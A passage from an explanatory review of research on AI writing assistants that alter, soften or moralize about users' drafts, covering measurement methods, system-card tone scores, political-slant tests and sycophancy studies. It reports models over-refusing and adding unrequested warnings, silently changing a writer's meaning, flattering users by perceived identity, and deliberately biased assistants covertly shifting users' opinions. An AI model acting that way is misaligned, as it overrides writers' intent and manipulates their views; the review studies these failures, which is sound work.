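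In all nine models, moderate positions became extreme more often than extreme ones became moderate. With GPT-5.4, moderate positions became extreme in 32.8 percent of all results, and extreme ones became moderate in only 0.2 percent.

But the reading step may have caused part of this exaggeration. Nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned". When the assigned position was "disagree", GPT-5.4 consistently read the arguments as strong disagreement, but the human majority did not. The "agree" arguments went wrong at the writing step, since the human majority judged that all 20 disagreed with abandoning AI.

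One AI model argued for keeping AI when told to argue against it. This may not reflect ideology, although it looks like the clearest case of it in these experiments, because it is only one proposition and Liu and colleagues found that models also made mistakes with negations and with propositions containing words like "ban". Over all 112 propositions, GPT-5.4 preserved "agree strongly" 99.6 percent of the time, so it doesn't generally avoid one-sided arguments. It had much more trouble preserving mild positions.

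On balance, a house style explains these results better than a political agenda does. The models' prose is impersonal, compressed and emphatic, and it tends towards neutrality mostly when the writer hasn't supplied a view. A house style can still hurt one side more than the other. If a model tends to end on the promise of a technology, the edit weakens a critic's argument more than an enthusiast's, even if the model treats both drafts the same way.

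### Training a model to preserve meaning

If models change meaning because their training doesn't specifically penalise it, adding such a penalty should help. Ziegenbein and colleagues tested this by training a small Llama model to make rude, overheated or unclear arguments from online discussions more appropriate. The model proposed edits that a writer could accept or reject one by one.

During training, the model received a numerical reward for each set of edits. Every edit had to pass three automatic tests:

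- The edited sentence had to stay close in meaning to the original, as measured by an embedding model.
- The edit could not make the sentence less fluent.
- The pattern of kept, deleted and added words had to resemble human editing, based on a collection of about 172,000 human edits.

The total reward was R = α · r_arg + (1 − α) · r_edit, where r_edit is the share of edits that passed all three tests and r_arg is a classifier's score for how appropriate the argument was after applying only those edits. The weight α sets how much appropriateness counts relative to passing the tests. Because failed edits did not count toward r_arg, the model could not get a high reward by replacing a rude argument with a polite but different one.

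The researchers tested the trained models on 225 inappropriate arguments. Before the special training, 82 percent of the Llama model's edits passed the test for preserving meaning, and 40 percent made the argument appropriate. Training for appropriateness alone made 90 percent of the arguments appropriate, but only 66 percent of the edits passed the meaning test. With the full reward, 92 percent passed the meaning test, but only 42 percent of the arguments became appropriate.

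Those percentages may overstate how much training helped the model preserve meaning, because it was trained on the same test used to measure this. Human raters scored similarity of meaning at 4.29 out of 5 before training and 4.41 after, which was not a significant difference. GPT-5, with only a prompt, passed the test for meaning 94 percent of the time and made 62 percent of the arguments appropriate. When edits had to pass all three tests, it did slightly worse than the trained model, at 62 percent compared with 67.

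Repeated editing undid some of the gains. When the researchers fed the trained model's output back to it for 11 rounds, each edit stayed close to the sentence it changed, but the whole argument drifted well away from the original. Human raters still ranked the eleventh version first for overall quality 82 percent of the time, though they were judging other people's arguments, and the writers might have liked the changes less. Someone who asks an assistant five times to make a text "a bit more polite" is more likely to notice this drift by comparing the result with the first draft than with the fourth.

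The paper warns that such a tool could become "tone policing" that sanitises passionate or culturally specific ways of arguing. It recommends that a human author approve each change.

### What writers accept and come to believe

That recommendation assumes that writers will check. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their opinions on political propositions as a rating, bullet points or a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph expressing each opinion. The researchers asked participants to edit the new paragraph until it reflected their view, but they edited only 23 percent of the paragraphs, and most of those edits were minor. Some participants may have left a paragraph alone because it was accurate. Others may not have cared much about the randomly chosen topics. A columnist would probably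 take more care.

Other experiments test whether an assistant can also change what the writer thinks. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 Americans write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue that social media is either good or bad.

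Participants with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. Laziness alone does not explain this, since participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. Those who finished quickly shifted most towards the assistant's view, but those who took four to six minutes also shifted.

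Participants' answers to a later survey also shifted. In the control group, 35 percent said social media is good for society, compared with 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant. The effects were 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, both usually considered small. Even among participants who disagreed with their assistant, only 30 percent noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

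The researchers needed two hidden instructions to keep GPT-3 arguing for its assigned side. With only one, placed at the start, its suggestions switched sides when participants argued strongly for the other view, so the researchers inserted a second just before each participant's latest sentence. An ordinary assistant without such instructions might well have gone along with the writer. The study therefore shows what a deliberately biased assistant can do, but it doesn't show whether the assistants people normally use have the same effect.

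*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the effect in two experiments with 2,582 participants, again using assistants that the researchers had made biased. Dolan (2026) describes the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In it, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education, some with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured it. Those given suggestions ended up with opinions nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone.

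Another group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, and their opinions moved less, so getting suggestions while writing had an effect beyond that of the arguments themselves. One explanation is that people infer their opinions partly from what they have just written. But opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 percent of users who accepted no suggestions, so adding the assistant's words to their text can't be the whole explanation.

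The 2023 study had not asked for people's opinions before they wrote, so in the second experiment the researchers recorded the views of 1,097 participants weeks in advance. Each participant then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Views moved towards the position of the biased assistant, a version of GPT-4, and did not move in the control group. Telling people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, made no difference. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so the shifts may fade.

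In both studies, suggestions appeared while people were still working out what to say. A writer who asks for a proofread has already taken a position, and may resist a softened version or never notice it. Neither study tested whether people believe their own argument less after reading a weaker version of it.

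## How is moralizing measured, and how common is it?

No public test appears to measure how often AI assistants moralize, unasked, in feedback on users' drafts. Researchers have measured political bias in answers to questions, resistance to users' values in all kinds of conversations, and moralizing tone in simulated chats. The published rates range from under 0.01 percent to about 5 percent, but they are hard to compare because researchers counted different faults and divided them by different totals.

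### Turning a tone into a number

To measure a tone, researchers collect a model's answers to a chosen set of prompts. They write a rubric that defines the fault and the grading scale, then have people or another language model, called a model judge, grade the answers against it. The researchers should also check that graders agree with each other and that the model judge agrees with people.

Small choices in the rubric can greatly affect the scores. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), a technical paper on language models' behaviour, includes the instructions for a judge that scores a model's answers from 0 to 100 for impoliteness. The definition covers dismissing the user's perspective and using a condescending tone, which would catch many lectures, but it also covers "overly direct language" and a lack of pleasantries. Feedback on the rent control op-ed that read only "50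 percent should be 15" might therefore score as rude, while a courteous paragraph about tenants' dignity might score close to zero.

Moral vocabulary can also mislead a judge. Among passages that models and human annotators mostly classified the same way, Becker and colleagues found many moral words in 90 percent of those both agreed were moralizing and 25 percent of those both agreed were not. Modal verbs, such as "should" and "must", appeared in 71 percent of the first group and 22 percent of the second. A judge that relied on these cues would do well on newspaper articles and debates but might do badly on writing feedback, because an editor who discusses a column about fairness has to repeat its moral words, and much ordinary editing advice contains "should".

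*SWAY* (2026), a study of sycophancy, avoided the need for judges by using only questions with two possible answers. That works for counting how often a model changes its answer under pressure, but not for detecting moralizing, which appears in free text. *SWAY* also warns that a model could score well by ignoring everything users tell it. A test of moralizing would have the same weakness, since an assistant that returned every draft unchanged would never moralize.

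### OpenAI's test of political bias

OpenAI built its 2025 evaluation from about 500 questions on 100 topics, taken from US party platforms and cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five versions of a question: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged version for each side. For example, the neutral question about the border asks what role it plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative version says the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't used, and the charged liberal version asks why the country funds "racist border militarization".

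OpenAI also wrote reference answers as examples of objective replies, and used them to develop the rubric and check the grader. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, looked for OpenAI's five kinds of bias, such as dismissing the user's viewpoint or stating political opinions as the model's own. It gave each answer an overall score from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

The older models scored 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and OpenAI said the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. That implies a score between about 0.075 and 0.097, depending on which older model is the baseline. A score of 0.107 could come from a slight fault in nearly every answer or a serious fault in one answer in ten, so it doesn't mean that 10.7 percent of answers were biased. Even the reference answers scored above zero, so part of each score reflects the strictness of the rubric.

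Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, and charged ones produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions had the strongest effect. The bias was mostly personal opinions, one-sided coverage or amplification of the user's slant. Dismissing the user's viewpoint and refusing to answer were both rare.

This is some evidence that OpenAI's models in late 2025 did not constantly scold people for their politics. On these questions, the models were more likely to join in with the user than to put the user down. But the rubric penalises political bias, so it can miss politically neutral moralizing, such as an appeal for more civility in public debate when the user only asked for proofreading. The prompts were also all questions, so the evaluation didn't test how the models would have treated a draft.

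### One in ten thousand of what?

OpenAI applied the same method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show any signs of political bias. It attributes this partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. The total includes recipes, computer code and holiday plans, where political bias is unlikely to appear.

Suppose that exactly 1 reply in 10,000 is biased and that 1 in 100 is about politics. A million replies would then include 10,000 political ones and 100 biased ones. If all the biased replies are political, the rate among political replies is 100 in 10,000, or 1 in 100. If only 1 reply in 1,000 is political, the rate rises to 1 in 10. In general:

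rate among political replies = rate among all replies ÷ share of replies that are political

OpenAI did not publish the political share, so outsiders can't do this conversion. The conversion matters because a columnist who submits three political drafts a week would get a biased reply about every eight months if the rate were 1 in 100, but about once every 64 years if it were 1 in 10,000.

The estimate also depends on how many cases the grader missed. If OpenAI counted only the replies that its grader flagged, the low total can't include many false alarms, but the grader could still have missed many cases.

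The rate of excessive praise in AI responses can vary widely by subject. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), human annotators found unwarranted praise in 17.0 percent of GPT-5.4's responses and 18.6 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. For GPT-5.4, the rate was 0.0 percent on economics questions and 49.6 percent on moral reasoning tasks, so the overall figure depends on how many questions of each kind the researchers included. Moralizing probably varies by subject too, so an average across feedback on spreadsheets and opinion columns would be of little use to a columnist.

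### How often Claude resisted users' values

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) studied real conversations instead of test prompts. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude in one week of February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer required interpretation and didn't rest mainly on facts. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read and classified the conversations, and no person saw them.

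One of the classifications was how Claude responded to the values a user expressed. Mild resistance meant subtly introducing other values. Strong resistance meant promoting opposing values or refusing the request. Reframing meant acknowledging the user's concern while steering towards a different perspective. The published percentages add up to 64.3, the share of conversations in which the user expressed any values, so they are shares of all the subjective conversations. Dividing them by 0.643 gives the rates for conversations where Claude had a user's values to respond to:

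| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of subjective conversations | Share of those with user values |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 43.9% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 22.6% |
| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 4.7% |

The two kinds of resistance together appear in 5.4 percent of subjective conversations, or 8.4 percent of those with user values. The same chats make up 2.4 percent of the original 700,000 conversations, which is the overall rate of resistance if the discarded conversations contained none.

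None of these figures is a rate of unsolicited moralizing. Strong resistance mostly occurred when people wanted harmful, explicit or unethical content, such as hacking techniques. Reframing was most typical of conversations about mental health and relationships, where people often want advice, and a different perspective may be part of that advice. On the other hand, the classifier might well have counted an edit as support if it was helpful but ended with a short sermon. Some plain proofreading may also have dropped out at the start, because correcting a comma requires little interpretation.

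How openly Claude expressed its values is a better clue. Claude stated values outright more often when it resisted or reframed than when it supported the user, and these values mostly concerned ethics, honesty or knowledge, such as "harm prevention" and "epistemic humility". This suggests that moral language is concentrated in a minority of conversations, so most users would seldom see it and a few would see it often.

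Human reviewers found that the values Claude extracted represented the conversations accurately 98.8 percent of the time. The share of conversations in which users expressed values is less certain. The response classifier found user values in 64.3 percent of conversations, but a separate step that listed users' values found them in only 45.1 percent, probably mostly because it counted only explicitly stated values. The denominator therefore differs by 19 percentage points depending on which step is used. The data are also old, since 91 percent of the conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has replaced several times.

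### Tone scores in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's recent cards include a score for what it calls "wet blanket" behaviour, an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing tone toward the user. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, also includes a score for condescension, which includes a superior or lecturing stance. These are one model with different safeguards.

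The scores come from an automated audit. One model, the investigator, invents a situation and usually plays the user. Another model grades the conversation on several dozen qualities, using a scale up to 10. For the September card, Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigations per model, based on about 2,100 scenarios. Mythos 5.1 did worse than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on the wet blanket score.

This shows that newer models don't necessarily moralize less, but it doesn't show how often either model lectures. Anthropic warns that the scores' absolute values are hard to interpret because the judge grades nearly every conversation on every quality, including qualities that are unlikely to come up in it. The scenarios also include many attempts at misuse, where some discouragement is appropriate. The score also combines moralizing with other faults, so a model that criticized a novelist's plot too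 harshly would get a worse score even if it never mentioned ethics.

The September comparison already concerns an older generation, because Anthropic has since released version 5.2 of both models. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card for version 5.2 in November, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

OpenAI's cards are less informative about tone. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports fewer unnecessary caveats than before, which would matter to users who found GPT-5.2 Instant preachy. But it covers disallowed content, mental health and medical questions, and gives no score for caveats or tone in general. The nearest result is a 4.0 percent improvement in how well the model hedges when a medical question has no certain answer, which has little to do with editing a column.

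### Why refusal tests miss lectures

Developers have measured over-refusal for longer than they have measured tone. XSTest, a well-known test from 2023, contains 250 safe requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. Graders record whether the model complies, refuses or partly refuses.

An assistant that corrects every comma in a column on immigration and then adds a paragraph about compassion gets the same refusal score as one that only corrects the commas, because both complied. Training can improve this score while making lectures more common. Suppose a model refuses 5 of 100 acceptable requests, and its developer trains it to complete those 5 with a warning attached. Over-refusal falls from 5 percent to zero, and the rate of unwanted warnings rises from zero to 5 percent.

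Something similar may have happened with Claude Sonnet 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026), the model did about the same as Sonnet 4.6 on over-refusal but worse on the wet blanket score. Anthropic staff who tried the model before release reported both over-refusal and "preachiness", especially when it answered without first writing out its reasoning. They noticed these problems more in earlier versions, so the problems may be milder in the released model.

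Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 5's worse wet blanket score may be linked to its improvement on sycophancy. If so, a developer that measured only flattery would see an improvement even though the model was discouraging users more. Evaluations therefore need separate scores for refusals, flattery and lectures.

### How far to trust a model judge

Model judges can agree on where answers fall politically but agree much less on how those answers shift between users. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had three model judges place answers on a political scale from left to right. When the user had revealed nothing about themselves, each pair of judges ranked the answers almost identically, with a correlation of at least 0.91, where 1 is perfect. For the study's main subject, how answers shift once users reveal their identity and opinions,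 the correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.38 to 0.76.

The same three judges also flagged "normative bias", meaning moral judgments or prescriptions that go beyond the evidence in the text. A flag counted only if a majority agreed. Normative bias resembles moralizing, but the models were prompted to give an opinion on a news article, so some moral judgment was arguably part of the task. A flag for unsolicited moralizing would also have to take the request into account.

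AI graders from different companies can apply the same standard differently. Anthropic tests political even-handedness with paired prompts, and its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes regrading 250 prompts with OpenAI's GPT-5 to check its own Claude graders. GPT-5 and the Claude graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed even though one of them, while polite and neutral, didn't do what the user asked. A model that graded writing feedback this way would overlook an assistant that responded pleasantly to a draft but didn't edit it as asked.

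Using a panel of judge models reduces the effect of any one model's quirks, but not of the biases they share. If developers trained all the judges on similar text and similar raters' preferences, the judges may all label a call for compassion as good manners and fail to count it as moralizing. Fu and colleagues assume that such biases stay about the same across their experimental conditions. That assumption is reasonable for comparing conditions, but it doesn't help estimate how common moralizing is.

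A judge model may also give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. GPT-5 thinking graded OpenAI's test of political bias and was one of the models that did best on it. Mythos 5 was the judge in Anthropic's September audit, where it scored better than its successor on the wet blanket measure. Favouritism alone doesn't explain all of the audit's results, because Mythos 5 often rated its successor higher than itself on other character traits. Using a second judge from another company would be an easy check in both cases.

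Human graders also have political views, but researchers can recruit them from both sides. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in how popular models discussed contentious topics. Agreement between people with opposing views is more convincing than agreement between three similar models. But these ratings still measure how an answer comes across, which isn't always the same as whether it is accurate or fair.

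People can also help to correct a model judge's count. They grade a sample of the same answers and work out how often the judge catches real lectures and how often it flags clean edits by mistake. Then:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

When moralizing is rare, a small error in the judge's assumed false-alarm rate can double or halve the estimate. Suppose a judge flags 3 percent of edits, catches 80 percent of real lectures and wrongly flags 2 percent of clean edits. The true rate of moralizing is then (0.03 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3 percent, and roughly two in three flags are false alarms. If the judge instead wrongly flags 2.5 percent of clean edits, the true rate is about 0.6 percent.

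### What a test of writing feedback would need

Existing tests cover parts of the problem. IssueBench uses realistic requests for help writing about political issues, and SpecEval checks models against their developers' published rules. A test of unsolicited moralizing would have to start from users' own drafts and specify what each request covers.

The judge would need to see the request, the draft and the feedback together. It should quote any sentence it flags so that a person can check it, then determine whether the sentence makes an ethical judgment or gives ethical advice, and whether the user asked for it or the task required it. Silent edits contain no moralizing sentence to quote, so finding them would require a separate comparison of the draft and the revised version.

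Such a test would also have to be large. If a model edits 300 drafts without lecturing the writer, its true rate of lecturing could still be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 edits with no lectures, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A company with automated graders can afford to run that many.

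## Does the pushback depend on the writer's politics or identity?

A low average rate of moralizing can hide unequal treatment. Suppose an assistant gets equal numbers of columns from progressives and conservatives and lectures 1 percent of the writers overall. That could mean 1 percent of each group, or it could mean 0.2 percent of the progressives and 1.8 percent of the conservatives, in which case the conservatives would have a fair complaint.

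Left-leaning answers to a questionnaire, often cited by people who say that assistants favour the left, show only the opinions a model states when asked. They don't show that the model slants the essays it writes, and a slanted essay doesn't show that the model treats users' drafts unequally. A model could agree that "rent control does more harm than good", write a balanced essay on the subject, and then proofread both the invented op-ed and its pro-tenant counterpart without comment. Another model could give neutral answers to every questionnaire and still soften only one of the two drafts.

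Most of the evidence concerns stated opinions or newly written text. The experiment that comes closest to feedback on drafts used school essays and varied the student's identity but not the essay's politics.

### How models lean when they write

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, tested for slant with 2.49 million writing requests assembled from real ones. They filtered 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots down to about 32,100 on political subjects, and used these to list 212 issues, such as capitalism and AI regulation. About 8,700 of the political messages asked for help with writing. Four graduate students replaced the issue in each with a blank and removed other details specific to it and any wording that took a side. They left the rest unchanged, including spelling mistakes such as "write me a poeem about". This produced 3,916 different templates.

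The researchers then worded each issue neutrally ("capitalism"), positively ("capitalism being good") and negatively ("capitalism being bad"). Combining the 212 issues, three wordings and 3,916 templates gives 2,490,576 prompts. For the experiments, they used 1,000 of the templates and collected five responses to each prompt from eight models, which were current in November 2024. The models wrote new text on an issue, so the results apply more to drafting than to proofreading. When compiling the issues, the researchers discarded groups of messages about grammar correction because these shared a task rather than a political subject.

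Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, sorted the responses into six categories: entirely favourable to the issue, mostly favourable with a brief mention of the other side, neutral, mostly critical, entirely critical, and refusal. The table gives the number of issues on which at least half of GPT-4o mini's responses fell into a single category.

| Wording | Only favourable | Mostly favourable | Neutral | Mostly critical | Only critical | Refusal | No majority |
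|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 12 | 55 | 69 | 20 | 24 | 0 | 32 |
| "being good" | 90 | 77 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 33 |
| "being bad" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 86 | 111 | 0 | 15 |

With neutrally worded prompts, GPT-4o mini took a consistent side on 111 of the 212 issues. Nearly everybody would want some of these leanings, as the issues it criticised most consistently included domestic violence, the Holocaust and racism. It stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion and on Democrats and Republicans. Its most consistently favourable texts were about gender diversity, helping the homeless, environmental sustainability, cutting carbon emissions and gender-inclusive language. Americans disagree about several of these, and a user who typed only "write a blog about gender-inclusive language" would probably have received one that argued for it.

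The other models behaved almost identically, with the clearest exceptions on China. Qwen 2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, was often neutral about Chinese internet restrictions, which the other models criticised, and mostly wrote favourably about China's political system.

Röttger and colleagues compared these leanings with party opinion on 20 issues, using votes by visitors to iSideWith.com. They placed models and voters on a scale from -1 (everyone opposes) to +1 (everyone supports). The models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of the 20 issues. Their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and about 0.8 from Republicans.

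On ten issues, though, the models were more extreme than the voters of either party, so they weren't simply copying Democrats. Democrats were almost evenly divided on the death penalty, at -0.04, while the models scored around -0.5. The comparison also depends on which 20 issues the website and the test happened to share, and the website's voters are volunteers, not a representative sample.

### Asking for one side and getting two

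The rows for "being good" and "being bad" are more relevant to a columnist, who rarely asks for a text about "capitalism" in general. In those rows, GPT-4o mini usually took the side it was given. It wrote consistently critical texts on 197 issues when asked for criticism, and consistently favourable texts on 167 when asked for praise. Some failures to praise were surely right, since the list of issues includes fascism and white supremacy.

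The model still often included points for the opposing side. Its typical text also mentioned drawbacks on 77 of the 167 issues it praised as asked (46 percent), and benefits on 86 of the 197 it criticised as asked (44 percent), so hedging was about equally common in both directions. Röttger and colleagues treat this hedging as a subtle distortion, because the user gets perspectives they did not ask for. These counts are less certain than those for overall direction. The classifier almost never mistook praise for criticism, but most of its errors confused "only" with "mostly", the labels that separate unhedged from hedged texts.

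A model can hedge praise and criticism equally often overall and still hedge left-wing and right-wing positions unequally. The more often GPT-4o mini wrote pure praise of an issue by default, the less often it wrote pure criticism of that issue when asked (a correlation of -0.65). Its default praise went disproportionately to environmental and social justice causes, so someone who asked for an attack on carbon targets would have been more likely to get a concession to the other side than someone who asked for a defence of them.

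This is good evidence that a model's slant can lead it to treat requests unequally, although the correlation covers all 212 issues, many of which don't divide the parties. The evidence is also two years old. Hedging in a new essay also differs from hedging in an edit, where the writer has already supplied the argument and the model only has to leave it unchanged.

### Two requests that differ only in politics

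Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a more direct test of unequal treatment. Each pair of prompts asks for the same kind of help from opposite political perspectives, for example on Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. The tasks included persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses on three measures:

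- Even-handedness is about whether both requests got equally helpful answers, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- Opposing perspectives is about whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for instance in sentences with "however" or "although".
- Refusals are answers in which the model declines to help or to discuss a viewpoint.

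Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 at 96, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94, GPT-5 at 89 and Meta's Llama 4 at 66. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9 percent for Llama 4.

The gaps among the top four mean little, because a gap of three points is smaller than the disagreement between graders. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 92 percent of the time, and human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 percent of the time. The setup also differed, because Anthropic tested Claude with its usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt.

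Newer Claude models score close to the maximum for even-handedness. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all reached 99 percent, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run website. The site could not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error. It ran 36 mirrored prompt pairs of its own, and a judge model from another company rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. When the site repeated some pairs, it found stronger signs of unequal answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than from Claude.

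Thirty-six pairs are too few to check a figure of 99 percent. A model that was even-handed only 95 percent of the time would still score 36 out of 36 about one time in six.

An assistant could also get full marks while moralizing, as long as it lectured both sides equally. The measure can also conflict with accuracy. It checks for equally strong evidence on both sides, but the evidence on some questions, such as whether rent control reduces building, favors one side. A model that represented the evidence accurately would then write a better-supported essay for that side and lose marks.

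Anthropic's listed tasks don't include editing a user's draft, but the method would be easy to adapt. The invented op-ed inflates a 15 percent cut in rental supply to 50 percent, and a matching op-ed from the other side could shrink it to 5 percent. Both figures are wrong by a factor of about three in the writer's favour, so a fair assistant should question them equally often. The test would have to be fairly large. If an assistant lectured 2 percent of writers on one side and 4 percent on the other, researchers would need about 1,140 drafts from each side to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

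### Is "however" fair or intrusive?

Anthropic's measure of opposing perspectives scores favorably what Röttger and colleagues count as distortion. Suppose a user asks for a persuasive essay against rent control, and the model adds, "However, tenants in controlled flats benefited greatly." Anthropic's measure treats that sentence as a sign that the model considers counterarguments. In *IssueBench*, the same sentence moves the essay from "only critical" to "mostly critical", which is further from what the user requested.

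Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46 percent of its answers, the most of any model tested, and Sonnet 4.5 in 35 percent. In the system card for the later Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic cites a substantial increase in such acknowledgments during political discussions as an example of good performance. Yet Anthropic's list of ideal behaviours says Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions and generally avoid "unsolicited judgment or persuasion". It also says Claude should, when asked, make the best case for most viewpoints in terms that people who hold them would recognise.

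These aims are compatible if the task decides which one applies. Someone who asks a model to evaluate the evidence on rent control needs to see the other side. A counterargument can also strengthen a persuasive essay if the essay answers it. An unanswered "however" at the end of a column mostly weakens it, and the columnist may reasonably call that editorializing. Anthropic's test averages over all these tasks, so a rise in the overall figure could mean better analysis, weaker advocacy or both. Reporting separate figures for persuasive writing and analysis would settle much of the disagreement.

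The defence of adding unrequested counterarguments is that people publish what assistants write, and readers never see the prompt. A model that produces one-sided essays on demand for millions of users may leave public debate worse informed, even if every user is satisfied. This is a serious argument about generated text, but it has much less force when the user wrote the column and wants the commas fixed, because the one-sided argument already exists and the assistant adds nothing to it.

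### Models mostly bend towards the user

Fu and colleagues found that most models move toward the opinion a user states, the opposite of what we would expect if assistants habitually argued with people's politics. They gave 13 models short invented news items with evidence for both sides and asked for an opinion on each in up to 200 words. In one item, stricter air quality standards lead to a 22 percent rise in new renewable energy projects and a 12 percent rise in manufacturers' compliance costs.

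The researchers then repeated the request, adding a description of the user's political identity, a passage in which the user argued for one side, or both. The identities came from nine groups defined by the Pew Research Center, from "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives". Because the news item stayed the same, any change in the judges' ratings, which ran from -10 for far left to +10 for far right, came from the added information about the user.

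All 13 models moved towards the views they presumably associated with the user's identity, even when the user stated no opinion. Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7, two Chinese models, moved up to 9 points right for conservative users and 7 points left for progressive ones. Most models also moved towards stated opinions. Llama 3.3 70B's answers to right-leaning and left-leaning users differed by 10.3 points, and Qwen3-32B's by only 1.1. No model refused to answer a user who stated an opinion but no identity.

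Kimi-K2.5 was the exception, and its behavior resembled ideological pushback. It leaned left when the user argued for the right and right when the user argued for the left, a gap of 5.2 points in the opposite direction from the users' opinions, so the pushback didn't favor either side. This pattern disappeared when the researchers added an identity to the opinion, and a right-leaning opinion then moved the model as much as 9.3 points to the right.

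A user's stated identity can lead a model to push back against the view the user actually argues. In a study by Fu and colleagues, when a user labelled a "Committed Conservative" argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi-K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B still moved almost 7 points to the right, in line with the stereotype rather than the user's argument. An assistant with a saved profile could therefore raise conservative objections to a Republican columnist's draft supporting a carbon tax that it would not raise with a columnist whose politics were unstated. Assistants increasingly keep such profiles, but the study tested opinions on news items, so applying the result to drafts remains a guess.

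Six of the 13 models also moved 1.2 to 4.0 points less for Faith and Flag Conservatives, the group furthest to the right, than for Committed Conservatives. These models tended to become more detached, for example by remarking that the text was aimed at Faith and Flag Conservatives. A religious conservative might well find such an answer colder than the one a more moderate Republican gets, but the model isn't lecturing them by being detached.

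The scores may not measure the size of these shifts accurately. In the paper's worked example, a model wrote that regulations can fall unfairly on small businesses but are "well-intentioned", and suggested "a more balanced approach". The three judges gave this mild paragraph an average of +8.5, on a scale where scores above 8 are meant for answers that explicitly put right-leaning values first. Human ratings of 100 responses correlated with the judges' scores at 0.63, which supports the general direction of the shifts better than their exact sizes.

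### Moral judgments beyond the evidence

Even without any information about the user, many of the models' answers were flagged by the judges for moral judgments that go beyond the evidence. The judges flagged 36 percent of the economic answers from IBM's small Granite model and 98 percent of the energy answers from Google's Gemma 4.

These rates don't measure unsolicited moralizing, because the models had been told to give an opinion, but they do show how the share of flagged answers changed when the models were given the user's identity. On technology, it fell from 78 to 41 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, while on diplomacy it rose from 70 to 94 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. Information about the user's identity can therefore make a model more or less likely to prescribe, depending on the model. The published rates pool all nine identities, so they can't show whether conservatives got more moral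 judgments than progressives.

Other flags suggest flattery. When users stated an opinion, 28 percent of answers left out one side's facts, up from 9 percent, and 38 percent treated one position as the only defensible one, up from 18 percent. A columnist who asks such a model for criticism is more likely to hear too little of the other side than too much of it.

### What happens when the model reads an argument

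A draft gives the model arguments as well as the writer's opinion. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) measured how far arguments alone can move a model's stated position. They took 107 controversial questions from Britannica's ProCon website, along with human-written arguments and quotations for each side. The questions ranged from gun control to whether golf is a sport. Nine models were asked neutrally worded questions and had to choose between two positions. They saw no arguments, balanced arguments, arguments three to one in favour of one side, or arguments for one side only.

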